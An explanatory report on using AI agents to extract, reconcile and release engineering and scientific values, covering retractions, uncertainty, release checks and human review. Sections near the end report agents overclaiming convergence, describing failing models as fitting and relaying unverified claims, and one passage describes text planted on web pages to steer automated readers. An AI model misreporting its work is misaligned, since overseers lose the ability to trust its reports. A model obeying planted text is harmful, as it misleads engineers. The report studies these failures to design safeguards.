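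Asking different models worked better than asking the same one repeatedly. Five runs of one model matched the reviewers 89.2 percent of the time, while one run from each of five models matched them 93.3 percent. The 89.2 percent seems to be an average across the models, since Gemini alone reached 91.8 percent with five runs. The advantage over a well-chosen single model may therefore be small.

Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when models tend to make the same mistakes. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to each question in a set of difficult science questions. When at least 80 percent of the answers agreed, the majority was wrong 48 percent of the time. Different models can also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose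 the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one set of tests. It also found that more accurate models had more errors in common.

Voting can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting could not identify which one.

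A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra answers. If the errors of any two answers have a correlation of r, then N answers are worth about as much as

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 between small models that were estimating quantities. At that correlation, 30 answers are worth only 1.65 independent ones, and five are worth about 1.5.

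These models were answering from memory or by reasoning. Models that read the same clearly printed table should have fewer errors in common, because the answer is on the page. But they will share any error in the document itself, such as a wrong column heading, and any text-recognition error if they all receive the same extracted text. If text recognition has turned 10⁶ into 106, five models may agree on 106. It would be better to give at least one model an image of the page, and a person should also check the original page for important values.

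## Weighing sources and reconciling values that disagree

Even if an agent copies every number correctly, the values it returns can differ by a factor of ten, or even a million. The engineer has to find out why before choosing one or averaging them.

### How far published values can spread

Lithium-ion batteries are a well-documented case. Engineers often simulate them with the Doyle–Fuller–Newman model, which follows lithium through the liquid electrolyte and into the small particles that make up each electrode. The model can need more than 20 numbers and about five curves, and many modellers take these from papers. *Parameterising continuum level Li-ion battery models & the LiionDB database* (Wang, O'Kane and colleagues, 2021) reviews how researchers measure these values and collects more than 1,000 published data sets.

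Diffusivity, which describes how fast lithium spreads through a particle, typically falls between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻⁸ square centimetres per second. Measured exchange current densities, which describe how fast lithium crosses a particle's surface, also vary by several orders of magnitude.

Some of this spread is real. The diffusivities come from different materials, and within one material the value can change by orders of magnitude as the particle fills with lithium. Samples differ too, because lithium moves faster along the boundaries between crystals than through the crystals themselves, and cracks slow it down.

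Definitions account for more of the spread. An electrode particle is often a cluster of much smaller crystals, and Wang and colleagues note that the radius can change by a factor of 20 depending on which of the two a researcher uses. The radius then affects the diffusivity. In one common method, researchers apply a short pulse of current, record the voltage and calculate

D = (4 / πτ) · (r / 3)² · (ratio of two voltage changes)²

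where r is the radius and τ the length of the pulse. With the same voltage data, a radius 20 times larger gives a diffusivity 400 times larger. The table shows what this could mean for two laboratories that test the same electrode. The last column, r²/D, is roughly how long lithium takes to spread through a particle.

| Values used | Radius (µm) | Diffusivity (cm²/s) | r²/D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A, whole clusters | 10 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 42 minutes |
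| Laboratory B, single crystals | 0.5 | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 42 minutes |
| A's radius with B's diffusivity | 10 | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 11.6 days |
| Average of A and B | 5.25 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 23 minutes |

The two laboratories report different values for the radius and the diffusivity, but each laboratory's pair of values predicts the same battery behavior. An agent that takes the radius from one paper and the diffusivity from the other gets a badly wrong answer, even though both values are correct.

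Fitted values have a similar problem. Researchers can't measure some parameters directly, so they adjust them until a simulation matches a real battery. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Battery-Sim-Agent* that many different sets of parameters can produce nearly identical results. It's therefore safer to take a whole set from one paper than to combine values from several. Recalculating the values under a common definition would be better, but *Comprehensive parameter and electrochemical dataset for a 1 Ah graphite/LNMO battery cell* (2026) notes that authors often describe only the final parameters and the analysis procedure.

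Plain errors also cause disagreement, and the ratio between two values may reveal them. A ratio of 10 suggests a misplaced decimal point, and a ratio of 12 suggests the inch-and-foot mistake from the conductivity example. A ratio near 96,485 suggests that one paper's definition omits the Faraday constant. Wang and colleagues warn that this can happen with exchange current densities.

Selective publication is harder to detect because readers cannot see the missing results. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, measures it as the share of published hypotheses that papers present as successful, minus the share that hold up. For psychology, the estimate is 92 − 36 = 56 percentage points. Chauhan suggests the gap may be much smaller in engineering test fields. That seems plausible for routine tests, but researchers announcing a new composite have good reason to emphasize their best sample.

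### Counting measurements instead of papers

Five sources that agree may contain only one measurement. In this invented example, all five give the same shear strength for an adhesive.

| Source | Where its number comes from | New measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article, 1998 | The authors' own tests | 1 |
| Conference paper, 1999, same group | The same tests | 0 |
| Review, 2011 | The 1998 article | 0 |
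| Simulation paper, 2017 | The review | 0 |
| Datasheet | Not stated | Unknown |

In *The Search for Reliable Aqueous Solubility (Sw) and Octanol-Water Partition Coefficient (Kow)*, Pontolillo and Eganhouse (2001) looked for published values of how much the pesticide DDT and its breakdown product DDE dissolve in water, and how they divide between an oily solvent and water. They examined about 700 publications, following references until they found no new leads. In the most recent compilations, from 1994 to 1997, only 6 to 26 percent of the values were original data. Many of the other entries had an error in the number or the reference, or cited a paper that had taken the value from another source.

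The original values still spanned two to four orders of magnitude, and five decades of work had done little to narrow the range. Only 20 percent of the measured solubilities came with an estimate of precision. Renner reports that other scientists said the problem was not new and didn't significantly affect models or policy decisions. The effect varies by model, and an engineer can check it by running the calculation with the highest and lowest credible values.

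To count measurements, the agent traces each number to its origin, as in the citation check, and ordinary code counts the distinct origins. If a paper gives no reference, matching digits can suggest a shared origin. A conductivity of 9.2 in British inch units converts to 1.33 W/m·K, so two papers that report these figures may be using the same test. Papers from the same group may also describe the same samples.

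It's better not to leave this judgement to the agent's general impression of the evidence. Sharma and Suchdev cite an earlier benchmark in which agents favoured evidence they met early or repeatedly, and an agent will meet a much-copied number repeatedly.

### Retracted papers

The text of a paper often stays in circulation after a journal retracts it. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) estimates that a collection of scientific papers used to train language models contains about 12,200 retracted ones. For 79 percent of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. Among the matching retraction notices, 27 percent cited errors or unreliable results, 22 percent a paper mill or manipulated peer review, and 11 percent plagiarism. A plagiarised number may be accurate, but it comes from somebody else's measurement, so the engineer should look for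 the original.

Language models rarely identify retracted articles from memory. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models misclassified 82 to 88 percent as not retracted.

Search didn't solve the problem in tests from 2025. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. Three tools built for research didn't answer all five correctly for any paper. When asked for an overview of a topic, the nine tools included the retracted paper without a warning in 13 to 53 percent of cases.

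*AI misuse of retracted literature* reports that, on 93 questions about retracted stem-cell papers, ChatGPT based 74 answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53 and DeepSeek only one. DeepSeek's low count may reflect difficulty identifying the article behind a question, which ChatGPT did best, rather than greater care.

Asking a chatbot to screen a reference list for retracted papers doesn't work well either. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots on papers by Joachim Boldt, a researcher with many retractions, and by other authors who share his surname and first initial. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18 percent of Boldt's valid papers but about 4.5 percent of the other authors', which suggests they partly judged papers by who wrote them.

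Current models may be better at recognizing retracted papers, but a database lookup is more dependable. Gracia randomly sampled 397 papers that had been retracted at least two years earlier, and the index OpenAlex flagged 392 of them as retracted. MIT Technology Review reports that the research tool Consensus cited 18 retracted papers in one test, but only five from the same set after the company added retraction data.

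The retraction lookup has to cover files that the engineer supplies. Tay points out in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?* that a system may not recognise an uploaded PDF as retracted if the file has no watermark or header. The lookup also has to cover the original source of each number, because a review that copied a value from a retracted paper usually carries no warning.

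The agent should then see the result beside the text. Gracia tested five models on pairs of passages from EU laws, one with an error and one with the official correction. Without labels, the models chose the corrected passage 53 percent of the time. When each passage was labeled with its date and status, the four larger models chose correctly 99 to 100 percent of the time. The test used legal texts, not measurements, but a label like "retracted, 2024" takes almost no effort to add.

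Checking for retractions won't catch paper-mill articles that journals haven't yet retracted. A paper that barely describes its samples or doesn't report the spread in its measurements deserves little weight until an independent laboratory has obtained a similar value.

### Text planted for automated readers

Some web pages contain text written to influence automated readers, for instance to make an agent favour a product or disregard other sources. A person who opens the page may not be able to see this text. An agent should treat everything it retrieves as evidence to assess, never as instructions. The surrounding software should prevent retrieved pages from changing the specification or the list of inadmissible sources.

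Planted text can also be an ordinary-looking number repeated on many sites. Counting the tests behind a value, rather than the pages that repeat it, helps because fifty pages that trace back to no test add no measurements. If an engineer finds that a page contains text written for automated readers, it's sensible to exclude the whole page, including numbers that look harmless.

### Grouping before combining

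After removing copies and inadmissible sources, the engineer sorts the remaining values by material, direction, temperature, test method and definition. A value with an unknown condition goes in its own group. Sundaram and colleagues warn that extraction can make a result from one set of test conditions look like an intrinsic property of the material. Putting a value with an unknown condition in the nearest group would have the same effect.

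The engineer then plots each group with temperature on the horizontal axis and a different symbol for each test method, using a logarithmic scale for the values if they span more than a factor of ten. A slope shows that temperature explains some of the disagreement. Two separate clusters often mean that the papers left out a condition. A single distant point may be an error or an unusual sample, so the engineer should reread the paper before removing the point.

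Two values are comparable enough to combine if their measurement uncertainties can explain the difference between them. For values x₁ and x₂ with standard uncertainties u₁ and u₂, the test is

|x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

Conductivities of 1.33 and 1.60 W/m·K, each uncertain by 0.05, differ by 3.8 times their combined (root-sum-square) uncertainty. A ratio above about 2 or 3 suggests a real difference between the samples or the methods, and the agent should then report the range and the number of independent measurements, such as "1.33 to 1.60 W/m·K, two laboratories".

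### Calculating a lower bound

If a group contains enough comparable measurements, the engineer can calculate a cautious value from their mean and standard deviation, s:

lower bound = mean − k · s

For ten independent observations from a normal distribution, k is about 2.355. The bound then gives the same assurance as a B-basis value, which is 95 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of the material meets or exceeds it. If the engineer knew the true mean and standard deviation, a factor of 1.282 would be enough. The larger factor allows for the uncertainty in estimating them from only ten observations, and it rises to about 3.4 for five observations and 6.2 for three.

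Suppose ten conductivities have a mean of 1.60 W/m·K and a standard deviation of 0.12. The bound is 1.60 − 2.355 × 0.12 = 1.32, which is above the 1.25 that the earlier design needs.

Values from the literature often violate the assumptions behind this result. The ten conductivities may come from only two laboratories, with five values near 1.49 from one and five near 1.71 from the other. Most of the scatter is then between laboratories, and the engineer has closer to two observations than ten. For two observations, k is about 20.6 and the formula gives a negative conductivity, so two laboratories are too few to set a bound this way.

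Selective publication makes the bound too high. If an alloy has a mean strength of 500 megapascals and a standard deviation of 20, and researchers publish only the results above 500, the published values will average about 516, with a standard deviation of about 12. With ten of them, the formula gives a bound of around 488, but only about 73 percent of the alloy is at least that strong. Omitting the weaker results raised the mean and made the material look more consistent than it is.

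Papers also tend to report averages. If each published value is the mean of five specimens, averaging reduces the scatter between specimens by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The bound then applies to averages of five, but the designer needs one for single parts. The samples also may not represent the designer's material, because a laboratory that mixes 50 grams of epoxy by hand isn't sampling at random from a factory's output.

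### When the average describes nothing

An agent asked for one number may average the values it found and call the result a consensus. For the boron nitride composite that conducts 5.6 W/m·K in the plane and 0.833 across it, the average is 3.2, which isn't the conductivity in either direction. Using 3.2 for the 100-micrometre layer gives a temperature drop of about 3 degrees, when the real drop is 12.

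In the battery example, averaging the two laboratories' radii and diffusivities gives a spreading time of 23 minutes, although each laboratory's own values give 42. When values span several orders of magnitude, an ordinary average mostly reflects the largest. For example, the highest and lowest diffusivities average to 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is half the highest and 500,000 times the lowest.

A more useful answer lists each group of values with its conditions, range and number of independent measurements. If the design needs a single number, the agent can propose either the measurement that best matches the specification or a bound from one comparable group, and list the values it left out.

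## Deciding which values may drive an automated step

Somebody has to decide whether to trust a value before an automated step starts. A simulation or a pipetting robot runs with whatever number it receives, while a person who reads "1.33 W/m·K" in a report can stop and ask where it came from.

### How a wrong value spreads

Suppose a design uses 20 values, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that all of them are right is

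0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so nearly two designs in three contain at least one wrong value. For a 95 percent chance that all 20 are right, each value would need an error rate of about 0.26 percent.

Errors in a real design are rarely independent. If the agent takes all 20 values from one table and misreads its heading, all 20 are wrong, and checking any one of them exposes the problem. If the errors were independent, you would learn nothing about the other 19 values by checking one.

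One value can also affect several results. An engineer may use a density from a single paper both to calculate a part's weight and to convert its diffusivity into conductivity. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Molecular LLM Agents* that an error in an agent's text can lead to an invalid calculation, an expensive simulation or a physical experiment. In *Structure Before Intelligence*, Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026) planted such faults in two small workflows where one shared step fed two branches. A fault in the shared step made both final results wrong without triggering any of the required checks.

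### Ranking values by their effect

Most designs depend heavily on only a few of their values. For small errors, the change in a result y is approximately

Δy ≈ (∂y/∂p₁)Δp₁ + (∂y/∂p₂)Δp₂ + …

where each p is an input and each derivative is the rate at which the result changes with that input. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared terms. Because of the squaring, a term three times as large as another contributes nine times as much to the total variance.

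For example, suppose 10 watts per square centimetre cross 0.3 millimetres of copper, a 100-micrometre epoxy layer and 1.5 millimetres of aluminium. The total temperature drop is about 8.5 degrees, 7.5 of them across the epoxy. The uncertainties below are invented.

| Value | Uncertainty | Effect on the total drop (degrees) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductivity of the epoxy layer, 1.33 W/m·K | 20% | 1.50 | 74% |
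| Thickness of the epoxy layer | 10% | 0.75 | 18% |
| Heat flow | 5% | 0.43 | 6% |
| Conductivity of the aluminium, 160 W/m·K | 25% | 0.23 | 2% |
| Conductivity of the copper, 390 W/m·K | 5% | 0.004 | Under 0.1% |

The aluminium's conductivity has the largest percentage uncertainty but hardly affects the answer. Measuring the epoxy to within 5 percent would reduce the combined uncertainty from 1.75 degrees to about 1.0. Exact values for both metals would reduce it only to 1.73 degrees.

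The formula can be very inaccurate for large errors. If an agent uses the in-plane conductivity of 5.6 W/m·K when the correct figure is 0.833, the formula predicts that the temperature drop across the layer rises from 1.8 to 3.3 degrees, but the real drop is 12 degrees. For mistakes such as a wrong direction or unit, the engineer should rerun the whole calculation with the alternative value.

Sensitivity can also vary across the design range. Buonanno, Fabozzi and Valenti (2026), in *AutoEnergyDesign*, had agents choose energy equipment for an office building in southern Italy, using a simulation to calculate each design's cost over 25 years. Choosing an 800-kilowatt heat pump over a 700-kilowatt one added about €136,000, or 4 percent. Solar inverter size made no difference to the cost above about 340 kilowatts, but a smaller inverter would waste some solar power. Larger inverters added no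 cost partly because the model did not price inverters separately, so a low sensitivity may come from a simplification in the model.

A value that has little effect on a test's result is hard to check with that test. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (Frochte and Schmidt, 2026), agents built simulation models of devices from descriptions and measurements. For one device, a 1 percent error in a mass raised the simulation's error to about 13 times the measurement noise. For another, a 5 percent error in the damping left the error at 1.06 times the noise, so the model would have passed. The wrong damping could still matter if someone later used the model under different conditions.

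The engineer ranks the values by comparing each one's effect with the remaining margin. If the design allows a temperature difference of 8 degrees across the epoxy layer and the estimate is 7.5, the margin is half a degree. Uncertainty in the layer's conductivity could change the estimate by 1.5 degrees, three times the margin, so conductivity ranks first.

The ranking also depends on the step each value drives. Among values that could use up the margin, those that drive expensive or irreversible steps need the strongest evidence. Rerunning a simulation takes a few minutes, but replacing the epoxy in a thousand finished circuit boards is difficult.

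### A release check with five outcomes

A release check can do more than accept or reject a value.

| Outcome | When it applies | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Use freely | The result is acceptable over the value's whole credible range, and the step is cheap to repeat | A complete source record, with the document, quotation and unit checked |
| Use within limits | The evidence covers only some of the conditions | The same, plus limits that software can enforce, such as "25 to 75 °C" |
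| Use after a second source | The value could change the decision, and undoing the step would be expensive | A separate measurement under matching conditions that agrees within the uncertainties |
| Use after a test | The step is irreversible, or the published material may differ from the designer's | A measurement of the designer's own material under the specified conditions |
| Refuse | A required check has failed, for example because the direction is missing or a journal has retracted the paper | A new record without the fault |

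The second source has to report its own test. If the two measurements disagree, the engineer should find out why or test a sample.

Each outcome applies to one use of the value. The designer might use 1.33 W/m·K freely in a rough simulation, look for a second source before ordering prototypes, and test a sample before production. The software should therefore run the check again before an agent uses an old value for a new purpose.

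### What a check is worth

A check is worth its cost if it prevents a larger expected loss:

net benefit = p · s · L − c

Here p is the chance that the value is wrong, s is the share of wrong values that the check catches, L is the loss from using a wrong value, and c is the cost of the check, including delays from false alarms.

Suppose a conductivity value has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and a wrong value would ruin €20,000 worth of boards. Having an engineer read the paper costs €100 and would catch 80 percent of errors, so the net benefit is 0.05 × 0.8 × 20,000 − 100 = €700. A €600 laboratory test that catches 95 percent of errors would also be worthwhile on its own, with a net benefit of €350. But if the engineer reads the paper first and finds no problem, the chance of an error falls to about 1 percent. The test would then prevent an expected loss of only about €200, less than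 it costs. It usually makes sense to run the cheaper checks first, then recalculate whether the others are worthwhile.

Estimating p is the difficult part. An estimate based only on miscopied numbers would be much too low, because models in the extraction test by Romanov and colleagues misidentified samples far more often than they miscopied numbers.

Acharya and colleagues use a similar calculation to decide whether to release a result. If withholding a result costs W and releasing a wrong one costs an extra I, releasing it is the better choice when

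p < W / (I + W)

With I set to five times W, a result could have up to a one-in-six chance of being wrong, which is far too lenient for most engineering steps. If a wrong release does a thousand times as much harm as a delay, the limit on that chance is about 0.1 percent.

Some situations need a fixed rule that overrides this calculation. If an engineer estimates p at 1 in 10,000 and it is really 1 in 100, the expected loss is a hundred times the calculated figure. Nobody should rely on such an estimate when a failure could injure someone. A fixed rule should also block any value that fails a required check or lacks the statistical basis that a law or standard requires. The system built by Acharya and colleagues blocks a result if a required check fails, crashes or is missing, however low the estimated risk.

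They tested several policies on 60 cases with two results each. Some cases were clean, and others contained planted faults.

| Policy | Wrong results released | Correct results available at the end (of 120) | Average cost (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop everything at the first failed check | 0 | 48 | 13.0 |
| Stop only the affected branch | 0 | 64 | 15.5 |
| Repair failures, with required checks only | 37 | 83 | 11.1 |
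| Add checks where the estimated risk justifies them | 0 | 100 | 19.7 |
| Add about as many checks at random | 3 | 101 | 21.8 |
| Add checks to every result | 0 | 112 | 25.2 |

Checking every result required the most checks but produced the most correct results. Using risk estimates to choose what to check avoided 31 percent of the extra checks. However, random checking did almost as well, and 60 cases are too few to tell whether the difference was due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence for checking, but weak evidence for using risk estimates to choose what to check. It also didn't test ranking by effect on the result, because the risk estimates covered only the chance of an error.

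The zeros probably make the results look better than they would be in practice, because Acharya and colleagues included a silent error in one result only if at least one of the optional checks could detect it. The real literature may contain errors that nobody has written a check for.

### Separating proposals from actions

Two laboratory systems from November 2026 let an agent propose actions but leave final control to other software. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) gave an agent limited access to an instrument that separates and identifies chemicals. The experiment compared oxidants for making a dye, with 28 samples on one plate. The agent chose which sample to measure next and interpreted the results.

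Before the agent could start, a researcher had to approve the objective, instrument method, permitted samples, injection volume and maximum number of injections, and separately switch on agent execution. The software then checked every request against these limits and the state of the instrument. The agent did not need approval for each measurement, and it once submitted 13 samples over more than eight hours without a message from the researcher.

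The software refused or deferred 12 requests during 465 tool calls, and none of the 12 involved a doubtful chemical value. One came before the researcher had switched on agent execution. The others involved duplicate campaigns, repeated calls, samples already in the queue, a full queue or an instrument in use by another session.

Liu and colleagues describe the checks as "operational rather than chemical". If the agent took a wrong concentration from a paper and used it to plan the reactions, measuring the resulting samples would still be a permitted action. The approved limits could also contain a wrong value, because the agent drafts them for the researcher to review, and the software would then enforce that value.

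People did the chemical check on the dye's identification. Three chemists reviewed the agent's interpretation, and the team made the dye separately and compared the two signals. A test like this could also expose a wrong published value.

The limits could also be changed without approval. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the database. The change was deliberate and harmless, but any system that lets someone edit the limits this way needs to control and log that access too. The team also didn't test the emergency stop during the campaign.

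*Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also writes the procedures for its robots. In one experiment, it prepared cadmium sulfide quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow under ultraviolet light. A person supplied the initial information and approved the plan. The system then wrote a protocol of 236 commands for a pipetting robot and ran it in a simulator that matched the robot's software version.

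After review, the system froze the protocol by recording its hash. The software in front of the robot was set to reject any file with a different hash. Before starting, the system read the file again and required the equipment to be ready and idle. During the experiment, the robot arm had speed limits, its force sensors could stop it if it touched something unexpectedly, and a person could halt the whole workflow.

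These measures protect against changes to the protocol and against some collisions, but they don't show that the chemistry is right. If the agent had copied an incubation temperature from a paper on a different stabilising chemical, the simulator could still run the commands, and the hash would preserve the wrong temperature. Bai and colleagues say that chemical hazards need additional checks. They also cite tests on real robots in which GPT-6 Astra, the model they used, followed unsafe instructions, so the limits can't depend on the model refusing them.

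The release check has to happen before anyone freezes the protocol. Each number in the protocol file should have the identifier of its source record, and the software that passes the file to the robot should reject it if any value lacks approval for that use.

Restricting the form of a request can also help. *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool* (2026) describes systems that let a model make only validated tool calls. In *El Agente Gráfico* (2026), ordinary software does the validation and calls the model only when the workflow needs a scientific decision. A simulation tool built this way could require a unit, direction and temperature for every conductivity value. This would prevent an agent from omitting the direction, but not from supplying the wrong one.

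### Why an agent's own report is not enough

Agents sometimes hand over a result despite having evidence of a problem with it. In Frochte and Schmidt's experiment, agents built models in Modelica, a language for simulating physical systems. The agents knew how noisy the measurements were and had to report how far each model deviated from the measurements. A model passed if its error was at most √2 (about 1.4) times the noise.

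Of 138 graded runs on four simulated devices, 85 passed the construction and accuracy tests. In 40 others, the agent delivered a model whose error exceeded the limit even on the data used to fit it. In 23 of these 40 runs, the agent reported an excessive error or a limitation of the model. In another 11, it described the fit as close to the noise, although the error it reported was above the limit.

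The original task didn't state the limit, so a report that included an error warning wasn't necessarily misleading. A person could have read the warning and rejected the model, but an automated step that checks only for a finished file would have used the model anyway.

In a follow-up, Frochte and Schmidt added the limit to the instructions and repeated tasks that two of the agents had often failed. The agents passed in 13 of 24 runs, compared with none of 9 under the original instructions. In nearly all of the new runs, they compared their errors with the limit, and in none did they describe a failing model as close to the noise. Engineers should therefore give agents the acceptance criteria, but 11 of the 24 runs still failed.

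A report can also describe a different model from the one in the delivered file, so a check has to run that file. One agent reported fitted values within 0.1% of the correct ones but left its initial guesses in the file, and those guesses gave an error 750 times the noise.

Even a close match to measurements may not be enough to justify using a value in an automated step. One model of a battery-driven motor matched the measurements to within 1.03 times the noise, but it predicted that the motor would deliver 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy from 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy. The agent had fitted two separate numbers where physics requires one shared constant. An energy balance exposed the mistake, which more measurements of the same kind would not have done.

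The agents in AutoEnergyDesign claimed without support that their searches were finished. In two runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents tried a 750-kilowatt heat pump before adding any other heat source, found that it left a small amount of demand unmet, and moved to 800 kilowatts. They later added solar heating, which would have made a smaller pump sufficient, but never tried a smaller pump again. They then declared the search "Fully converged" or "complete", with designs that cost about €136,000 more than the best one. Claude Haiku 5.5 also frequently claimed convergence when a better design existed.

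Software outside the agent did enforce other rules. It blocked sizes outside the permitted range and restored the previous design whenever a change failed to reduce the cost. No run recorded an infeasible design as accepted. But the software did not test for convergence. A program that changed each major size by one step at the end would probably have exposed the oversized heat pump.

The problem also occurs outside engineering. In a test suite based on personal apps, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents claimed success in 75.8 percent of failures, counting only systems that explicitly signal when they have finished. Confident closing messages also misled language models that judged the agents' work, so asking a second model to read the first one's summary is a weak check. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can relay claims from subagents without verifying them,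 according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026).

The release check should therefore run in code outside the agent and read the source record and the original file, not the agent's summary. The agent may fill in the quotation and conditions, but only the checking software should be able to write "passed". The agent also shouldn't have permission to edit the limits or the checking software. In AutoEnergyDesign, the agents could have changed any file, so Buonanno and colleagues had to check the logs afterwards to confirm that the agents had followed the rules.

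Such logs aren't always available to outsiders. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 research systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that code had been released for 83 percent of them, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38 percent. A company that buys an agent should ask for these traces before connecting the agent to equipment.

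### Correcting a value after use

A journal may correct or retract a paper months after a value from it has entered a design. The source record should list every design that used the value, with the design's revision, the date and the step the value drove. Software can regularly repeat the retraction lookup for all sources in use and search these lists when a notice appears.

The first response is to block new steps that depend on the value. The engineer then repeats each affected calculation, starting with products already in service and steps that are about to become irreversible. Suppose a journal corrects a conductivity from 1.33 to 1.20 W/m·K. A design that requires at least 1.25 no longer meets its requirement, but one that requires at least 1.0 still does, so only its record needs updating.

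The search also has to include values calculated from the original number. If a lower bound came from ten measurements and a journal retracts the paper that reported one of them, the engineer has to recalculate the bound from the other nine. The multiplier for a B-basis bound then rises from 2.355 to about 2.454, and the mean and standard deviation will probably change too.

Recording exact versions prevents unnecessary recalls. In the experiment by Acharya and colleagues, some notices of a faulty input arrived after the software had released the results. The software linked each notice to a step in the workflow, not to the faulty version of the data, so under the policy that checked everything, it withdrew seven correct results that already used a repaired version. A notice about the first version of a paper should not stop a design that already uses the corrected figure from the second.

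## Human review and responsibility

Some values can't be released until a person has read the source. This requirement only helps if the person opens the source and notices any error in the value. Experiments and usage logs suggest that many people don't open it.

### What a citation does to a reader

Readers trust an answer more when it has citations, even irrelevant ones. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant links, while others got random links from earlier participants' questions.

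People trusted answers with random citations more than answers with none, but less than answers with relevant ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. In the few cases where people inspected random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations (average ratings of 7.55 and 7.73, respectively). People who were already suspicious may have been more likely to look, so inspecting the citations may not have lowered their trust.

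In a larger experiment, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) showed 4,927 US adults AI-generated answers to nine questions on subjects such as inflation and vaccines. Invented or broken references raised trust by about as much as valid ones. The random links in the first experiment may have done worse because their addresses were obviously off topic. An agent's bad citation for a design value will usually look relevant, so the larger experiment is probably the better guide.

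References had less influence on participants with a college degree or a job in technology. Engineers may therefore be harder to mislead, but neither experiment tested experts on questions in their own field.

### How often people open the source

Pew Research Center (*Google users are less likely to click on links*, 2025) used browsing records from 900 US adults. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, 2026) analysed logs from Asta, a literature-research service that includes a report writer called ScholarQA. Ouyang and Narechania (*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, 2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, but did not mention the references to them.

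| Source | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Clicking a link in Google's AI summary | 1% of visits |
| Haddad and colleagues | Clicking at least one link to a paper | 3.8% of low-quality reports, 5.5% of high-quality ones |
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation to see its address | 9.8% of cited answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicking a reference | About 12% for ChatGPT, the highest of the nine |

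Asta's users are the most similar to engineers looking for a design value. Their click rate understates how much they checked, because ScholarQA can also show the supporting excerpt beside the claim. Users opened these excerpts 27 percent more often by their fourth query than on their first, so people may check more when the evidence is beside the claim.

In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, a survey of 1,503 US respondents by Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), many said that they check AI output. People may say this truthfully and still check only a small share of the answers they get. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 42 percent of the participants who saw citations checked at least one, but more than 90 percent of the cited answers went unchecked.

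The agent may not have opened the source either. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models opened between 9 and 30 percent of the links they cited, depending on the model and question set. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 opened less than 4 percent. The models may also have read some of the text in their search results.

Showing a model's uncertainty can direct people's attention to doubtful answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested several ways of doing this. When the display marked uncertainty for individual relations within an answer, participants clicked links in 20.4 percent of trials where the AI was wrong and 11.8 percent where it was right. Without any uncertainty display, the two rates did not differ significantly. Even with the best display, participants clicked no links in about four out of five trials where the AI was wrong.

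### What reviewers miss

Reviewers can miss errors even when they open the evidence. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44 percent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct assessments. They also changed their own ratings almost as often after a correct assessment (17 percent) as after a planted error (21 percent), so some experts seem to have noticed a problem without acting on it. Checking a number against a table should be easier than judging a lesson, but a review form for design values should still block any value a reviewer objects to.

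Reviewers may also become less effective as agents improve. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Suppose 5 percent of an agent's values are wrong and the reviewer catches 80 percent of those errors, so 1 percent of the values are still wrong after review. A better agent gets only 1 percent wrong, but the reviewer, who now rarely sees an error, catches half of them. That leaves 0.5 percent wrong, so reducing the agent's error rate to a fifth has only halved the error rate after review.

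The number of values to review is also a problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated approval requests wear down scrutiny until people approve by reflex. This is a general warning, not a measurement, so a company would have to find out for itself how many values its reviewers can check carefully.

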